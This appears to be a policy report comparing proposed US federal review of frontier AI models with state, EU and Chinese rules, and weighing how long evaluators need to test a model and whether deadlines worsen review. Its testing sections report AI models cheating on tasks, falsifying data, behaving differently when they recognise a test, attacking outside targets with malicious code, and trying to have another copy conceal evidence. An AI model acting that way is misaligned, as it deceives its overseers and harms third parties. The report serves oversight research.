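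Khan describes Anthropic's approach as similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail testing. The framework itself is more tentative. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and lists options for lawmakers. Under the strongest option, an agency could impose penalties and bans directly. Under a weaker one, it would have to sue, although in an emergency it might be able to impose a temporary measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk and limit it to acting on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

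CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October. Under the bill, evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. Companies may pay their evaluators, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce can then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, and no other part of the government may suspend it.

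To meet the threshold, a risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The June framework would have let an agency act on a "significant" risk, even if the harm was not imminent.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One reason to agree is that the draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before a model went offline, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first.

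On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that goes further than the October draft. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. It also includes independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models. Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would slow the developer even if the reviewers finished early. None of the other proposals includes a similar wait.

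### The FRONTIER Act before a release

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of their risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. A company could therefore release a model before any official had read the report.

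Larger developers would also have to file an annual registration to develop or deploy a frontier model. They would have to provide the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The registration differs from a licence because the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model seems dangerous.

The bill would require the largest developers to have a licensed private evaluator, which it calls an independent verification organisation. The requirement would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The evaluator would have continuing access to the company's records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

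After each report the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations. The evaluator then has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough, and the developer must send the results to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information invalidates an earlier assessment, a faster version of the process gives each side seven days. An unfavourable report does not by itself keep a model off the market.

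Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, some developers might not need one until the second half of 2028. The power to issue emergency orders is not subject to these delays.

### How a FRONTIER Act stop order would work

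An evaluator that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines the term as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to one of several listed disasters, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. As in Anthropic's draft, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The 72 hours start when the evaluator decides, so they don't limit how long it takes to decide. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

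The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of risk. The order can restrict a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

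According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days. Under the full text, it can expire sooner if the developer requests a hearing. The developer has ten days to request one, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of receiving the request. The order then expires seven days after the ruling, unless the 45 days run out first or a final order replaces it.

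If a developer requested a hearing the day after it received the order and the Secretary took the full 30 days to rule, the ruling would come on day 31 and the provisional order would expire on day 38. If the developer waited until day 10 to request the hearing, the ruling could come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary only five days to issue a final order.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and only after ruling on any hearing request. If the Secretary had not ruled by day 45, the provisional order would expire and could no longer be made final. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts, and the developer would be free to release the model.

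Final orders last 90 days. The Secretary can renew them for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new written finding on the current facts each time. A developer that has fixed the problem can ask for an order to be lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The bill does not specify what happens if the Secretary misses that deadline.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. This burden of proof is a weaker protection for the developer because the Secretary also makes the ruling, even if another official runs the hearing.

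A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary makes it final, except on constitutional grounds. If the order lapses instead, no court would ordinarily review it, even though the company could have lost 45 days of sales. Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a timetable within ten days of the filing and can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Either side can appeal to the DC Circuit.

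Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, because officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

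### The two other House texts

The Great American AI Act draft was broader than the FRONTIER Act and had weaker safety provisions. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to third-party audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions. CAISI would gain a statutory basis and issue voluntary guidelines, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft.

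The draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify overriding state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of the draft with narrower preemption, tighter deadlines, and no sections on the workforce, cybersecurity or research.

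The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on accidents and would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defy an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

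The bill's definitions leave a large gap because they cover only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast noted in its report on the bill that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department might therefore have had no power to act on the incident that prompted the bill.

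### The proposals closest to licensing

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to create a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code and model weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

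The bill makes participation in testing a condition of deployment, but it sets no standard that a model must pass and no deadline for the department to finish. A developer that had supplied everything could argue that it was free to release its model while the tests were still running, and the department could reply that it needed more material first. Without a deadline, such a dispute could turn the testing requirement into an informal veto. The bill does not set up a permanent system, but the department would have 360 days to recommend one to Congress.

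Under Jayapal's framework, high-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would also need a charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would charter companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones.

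Requiring Congress to approve individual companies would be very slow and would expose each decision to party politics. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter. The framework is better evidence of what some Democrats want than of how a workable review would run.

Two earlier licensing proposals did not become law. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest AI systems. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill from the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

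### State, European and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law requires developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. The Illinois legislature passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the spring, shortly before the Great American AI Act draft appeared (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act treats the three as closely related laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

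The EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of the company learning that it will. This notice does not start a review that must end before release. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European and state rules still differ on key definitions and on which models to cover.

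China comes closest to an approval regime in practice. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The underlying rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete filing or explain why an incomplete one has failed. These rules also let companies file up to ten working days after a service starts, but regulators expect providers of generative AI to finish the process before launching publicly. The separate registration of the models themselves can take months. Much of the review concerns political and other prohibited content, so its speed is a poor guide to how long it would take to test a model for dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

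## How long do AI institutes get to test a model before release, and what can they do in that time?

Outside evaluators usually have between three days and three weeks with a new frontier model before its developer releases it. In that time they can run tests they have already prepared, and some short tests have uncovered serious flaws. Evaluators seldom have time to design new tests, and they cannot rule out dangerous abilities or tendencies with much confidence.

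### Published testing windows

Developers mostly decide whether to disclose how long an outside test lasted. Most of the durations below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it is weaker evidence than the documents it quotes.

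The other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is a nonprofit that tests how much models can do without human help. Apollo Research, another nonprofit, looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. "Reasoning" in the table means the chain of thought that a model writes out before it answers. A dash means the source gives no information.

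| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model | Access | Limits the evaluator stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | — | — | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week | — | — | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | — | "Only three weeks" | miclchen |
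| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 1 week or less | Early snapshot | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints, with reasoning | Few reasoning records reviewed; one comparison unfinished | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week | — | — | miclchen |
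| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo | — | Two checkpoints | Necessary experiments would take too long to develop | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | — | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, reasoning | No robust measurement of ability | METR |
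| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version, with reasoning for 2 days | Low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | — | — | Simulations only; few behaviours tested | OpenAI |

Developers need time between the end of testing and the launch to act on evaluators' findings. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. That left Anthropic about three days, including a weekend, to respond.

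Little is recorded about how long institutes tested some of the most capable models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. We cannot tell from the publication date when testing began. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September 2026, but gives no duration. Anthropic submits its systems to both CAISI and UK AISI before deployment, according to its *Policy* page, which also doesn't give the length of testing.

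Google discloses less. Outside groups had an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, according to miclchen, who gives no testing period for any later Gemini model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. CAISI's 2026 agreement with Google allows testing before release, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions no minimum period.

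It is also hard to tell whether testing windows are getting shorter. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, but did not say how long each expert had the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, but the later figures for outside testers show no clear trend. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, while Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

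The EU's voluntary code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often get much less than that. The EU's recommended minimum is close to the 30-day maximum in the June executive order.

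### What evaluators do during a window

UK AISI tries to do much of the work before the model arrives. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff design and review their experiments and even draft the report in advance, leaving only details such as the final prompts and settings until they have access.

Getting access to the right version of a model can take up much of the testing period. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, on 14 November.

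Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model that has the skill for a task may still fail it because the tester phrased the request badly or the developer trained the model to refuse. Testers therefore try different prompts and build software, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools and work through a task in stages. UK AISI also wants a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off other safeguards.

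The choice of scaffold can change the result a great deal. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and below one hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although it could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who had time to try only the Codex scaffold could have badly underestimated the model.

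METR scores most of its tasks automatically, but not the longest ones. It asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to write a text adventure game and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, which would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final model and an earlier checkpoint made five attempts at each project between them. Every attempt failed, and METR's staff had to judge the results by hand.

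To test safeguards, specialists try to get past the model's refusals and filters. They often have to invent new attacks because the developer has already blocked the known ones. UK AISI found that this kind of expert testing gives deep insight but covers fewer subjects than automated tests, and that testers usually try each scenario only once.

Evaluators also need to repeat their tests, because a model can respond differently to the same request. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If each run carries the same independent risk, evaluators who made 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. They would need about 1,800 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

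People then have to check what the automated scores mean. METR used another model to look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The checking model flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff decided that 14 of them were real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from around 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR had used this kind of automated review in its evaluation of GPT-5, along with a checklist of questions for the developer. The checklist covers things outsiders cannot see, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the GPT-5 results. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

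In the last stage, the developer reads the evaluator's draft report, corrects misunderstandings and removes confidential details. If the evaluator has found a flaw, the developer also needs time to fix it, and the evaluator needs time to test the fix. Without that second test, nobody outside the company knows whether the fix worked or created a new flaw.

### What more computing power can speed up

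Repeated runs are the easiest part of testing to speed up. An evaluator with enough computing power and enough access from the developer can run thousands of attempts at once. Automated grading and transcript searches also get faster with more machines. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a series of tests once the estimate is precise enough, which frees computing power for tests whose results are still uncertain.

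A single long task is harder to shorten because the model has to finish each step before it can start the next. Extra machines let testers run more attempts at the same time, but each attempt still takes just as long. A faster version of the model would help, but it might not be the version the developer plans to release.

Other work depends on people and takes days no matter how much computing power is available. Specialists need time to think of new attacks. Studies of whether AI helps someone do a dangerous task need volunteers to attempt a safe substitute, some with the model and some with only ordinary tools such as internet search. Developers also need time to answer evaluators' questions. METR sent OpenAI its checklist on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November, more than a third of the way through its two weeks.

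Accidents can also interrupt a test. During a UK AISI cyber test in 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. UK AISI says it stopped all the runs within an hour, but then spent "hours and days" checking 122 runs with automated tools and human experts. A review like this could take up most of a three-day testing window.

UK AISI's early plan for dividing up its work gives a rough idea of how long testing takes in total. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they reveal something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual testing. The most serious cases then get extensive expert testing, and sometimes studies with volunteers, which can take several weeks.

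A model that needed all three rounds in sequence could therefore take more than a month to test. A 30-day limit would suit routine releases but might be too short for the models that worried UK AISI most. The institute called the plan a work in progress. It could save time by starting the expert work early when it expected a big jump in ability.

Charnock and colleagues are more pessimistic about short windows, arguing that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities because they lack time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests. But they assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. A larger team could do some of that extra work within the shorter window.

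### Why stronger models are harder to test

In May 2026 METR said that it could not reliably measure time horizons above about 16 hours with its current tasks, mainly because it had too few long ones. METR usually measures a task's length by paying people to complete it, which becomes slow and expensive when the task lasts several days. It also has to check that each task is fair, because a model can fail a broken task even if it has the ability being tested. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

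The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain the results can become. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
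|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — |

METR considered none of these figures robust. On the most important question, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

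Developers also run out of difficult tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer measure the limits of its ability. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily replace the company's junior researchers.

More capable models take longer to test, partly because each attempt at a task lasts longer and produces more for people to check. Evaluators also need new tasks and measurements of how long people take to complete them. They can prepare both before a model arrives, but if they have not, even a few extra weeks of testing may not be enough.

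### When evaluators could not reach a firm conclusion

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received two checkpoints, on 24 and 26 January 2026, ahead of a launch on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

The results of Apollo's GPT-6 Astra test looked reassuring. Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs of a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning it did, included reasoning that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

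When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments to understand why the model had attacked outside targets in a test. UK AISI had built a new simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It sometimes noticed that the environment was fake, and UK AISI did not yet know whether that explained the attacks. UK AISI published a post about the evaluation on 28 September.

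In other cases, the evaluator mainly lacked access. Many outside testers can only send a model requests and read its answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. They argue that testers who can also examine the model's internal calculations, or train it further, may find abilities that no practical number of requests would reveal. Deeper access also makes the developer's secrets easier to steal, so companies are reluctant to give it.

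OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. After testing the model, METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour. But if a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional test before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A longer testing window would not provide that access, though embedding an evaluator in the company might.

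### Flaws that short tests have found

A short test is much better at finding a flaw than at ruling one out, because one working attack proves the flaw exists. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of a session and impersonated the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

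UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI responded by changing the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. Burges Salmon says the institute's access before deployment, which included helpful-only versions and live signals from the filters, sped up the repairs. Burges Salmon does not say which repairs OpenAI finished before launch, so these cases are stronger evidence that short tests find real problems than that developers fix them all before release.

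OpenAI seems to have allowed more time for its next releases. It described the testing of GPT-5.6 before general release as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human attackers with large-scale automated tests. That description covers OpenAI's whole testing effort and does not show that any outside evaluator had longer with the model.

### Comparison with drug and reactor reviews

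These windows are much shorter than the 22 months the NRC spent on the Kemmerer reactor, or the roughly ten months US drug regulators allow for a standard review of a new medicine after accepting the application, but the comparison is misleading. Drug and reactor reviewers mostly examine evidence that the applicant has spent years producing, while AI evaluators have to produce much of their own evidence during the window. AI evaluators can also run thousands of tests in parallel, which a company testing a medicine on patients cannot do. A drug or reactor review ends in a legal decision, while CAISI and UK AISI only report what they found. A fairer comparison would add to these windows the developer's own months of testing, the evaluators' preparation time, and the time a regulator would need to make and defend a decision.

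## Do deadlines make reviewers' decisions worse?

Reviewers hurry as a deadline approaches, and some studies of US medicines have found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before their deadlines. Economists at the US Food and Drug Administration dispute that finding. Faster drug review still seems to have done patients more good than harm, but the deadlines came with money for extra staff, so not all of that benefit came from the deadlines.

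Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence for AI, so anyone who sets a deadline for AI review has to rely on these older cases and on estimates of how quickly testers find faults.

### The drug deadlines of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new medicines. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA was to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. In 1997 the 12-month deadline fell to 10 months.

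Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law compels the FDA to meet the deadlines, but *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them. A drug that was late no longer counted towards the year's target, so staff had a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry just after it.

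Carpenter and his co-authors examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For other drugs, approvals bunched around the twelfth month under the original deadline and around the tenth month under the shorter one. The deadline almost certainly caused the bunching, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have moved the peak by two months when the deadline changed.

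### The dispute over drug safety

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, there were few other drugs to compare them with. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data, and Carpenter returned to the question in the 2011 study, working with different colleagues and covering a longer period.

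That study followed 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. For the near-deadline drugs, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.3 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA.

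Those adjustments may not be enough, because none of them measures how doubtful the evidence looked to the reviewers at the time. Suppose one drug has clean trial results and another has ambiguous signs of liver damage. The FDA might approve the first in month seven and argue about the second until month ten. The second drug would probably have more safety problems later even if the FDA had no deadline.

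Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, make a similar criticism in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2011 study left out obvious explanations and contained several clear data errors. When they corrected the errors and added the missing factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA researchers later examined more than 200 drugs submitted from November 1997 onward and launched before 2010. Knowing how close each approval came to its deadline did not help them predict withdrawals or boxed warnings, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

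The FDA's researchers had better access to the agency's records than outside researchers did, but they were defending their employer. Their sample included only 11 safety withdrawals, so a few corrections can make a large ratio appear or disappear, and a real effect can easily go undetected.

A *JAMA* study that followed drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 until early 2017 had results closer to Carpenter's. According to BMJ's summary, the FDA approved 52 of the drugs within 60 days of their deadline, and 71 of all the drugs later had at least one safety event, such as a boxed warning. The rate of safety events was 1.9 times as high for the near-deadline drugs (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 3.1). However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others. If lack of time were the whole explanation, the quickest reviews should have had the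 worst results. More likely, straightforward drugs get through quickly and difficult ones take up all the time available.

Deadlines therefore plausibly affect drug safety, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is much too uncertain to use as a forecast of a deadline's effect elsewhere.

### Rushing when no law sets the date

Better evidence that haste itself does damage comes from dates unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers several thousand approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. No regulator in the study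 had a formal quota for the calendar year, so the economists concluded that officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

In the United States and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The gap was larger in years when a larger share of approvals came in December. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving showed the same pattern in the United States but not in Europe, which is consistent with the holiday causing it.

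Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing their weakest applications for review in December. They used application dates to work out when each US drug should have received its decision. Drugs approved in December were more dangerous than others, but drugs due for a decision in December were not. The drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, and in the US data the result held after adjusting for how widely doctors prescribed each drug. The researchers could not observe everything that might lead a regulator to finish one case before the holidays and leave another until January. But their result is harder to explain away than those of the deadline studies, because the end of the year does not fall at a fixed point in a drug's review.

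Removing a legal deadline would therefore not end rushed decisions. Officials would still face holidays, budget hearings, annual reports and calls from companies waiting for an answer.

Patent examiners work under time limits but without a single final date. They get a set number of hours for each application, and the allowance shrinks when they are promoted. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual US examiners through a series of promotions. As the hours fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents tended to be of below-average quality. Because the study compares the same people before and after a promotion, differences in talent between examiners cannot explain the result. Promotion might change examiners' habits in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if examiners need a reason to reject an application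 and have less time to find one.

### Did faster review help patients overall?

A regulator could make more mistakes under a deadline and still do more good, because patients get useful drugs sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to compare the two effects for the 1992 act and its 1997 renewal in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of faster access. They estimated that it added a total of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life across all patients.

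They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they held the act responsible for every drug submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that none of those drugs helped anyone. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun estimated the benefit of faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

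However, the "upper bound" counts drugs that left the market but not the harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a poor label or the wrong recommended dose, which might be much of the harm that rushed reviews cause. In a rough estimate that includes such harm, Cohen and colleagues attributed between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe to year-end rushing. They could not estimate the benefits of earlier approval and drew no conclusion about the net effect.

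The act also paid for more reviewers at the same time as it gave the FDA deadlines, so the life-years gained are evidence for the two changes together. A legislature that copied the deadline without the money could get much less of the benefit and more rushed decisions. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect of the deadlines may have been positive, but object that some of the harm fell on patients, whom the deadlines were supposed to help.

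The FDA set much shorter deadlines in 2025, when it introduced vouchers that promise some companies a decision in one to two months. These reviews would be the closest drug comparison to a 30-day AI review, but it is too early to know how safe the resulting approvals are. In the *JAMA* study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, so convincing safety data on the vouchers may not arrive until about 2030.

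### Why a deadline changes decisions

Some review time is wasted, as when an application sits in a queue for weeks or officials keep asking questions because nobody wants to sign the decision. A deadline that removes only this kind of delay does not make decisions worse. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne O'Connell set out the benefits and risks of time limits that Congress imposes on agencies. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends mostly on how much of the existing delay was wasted.

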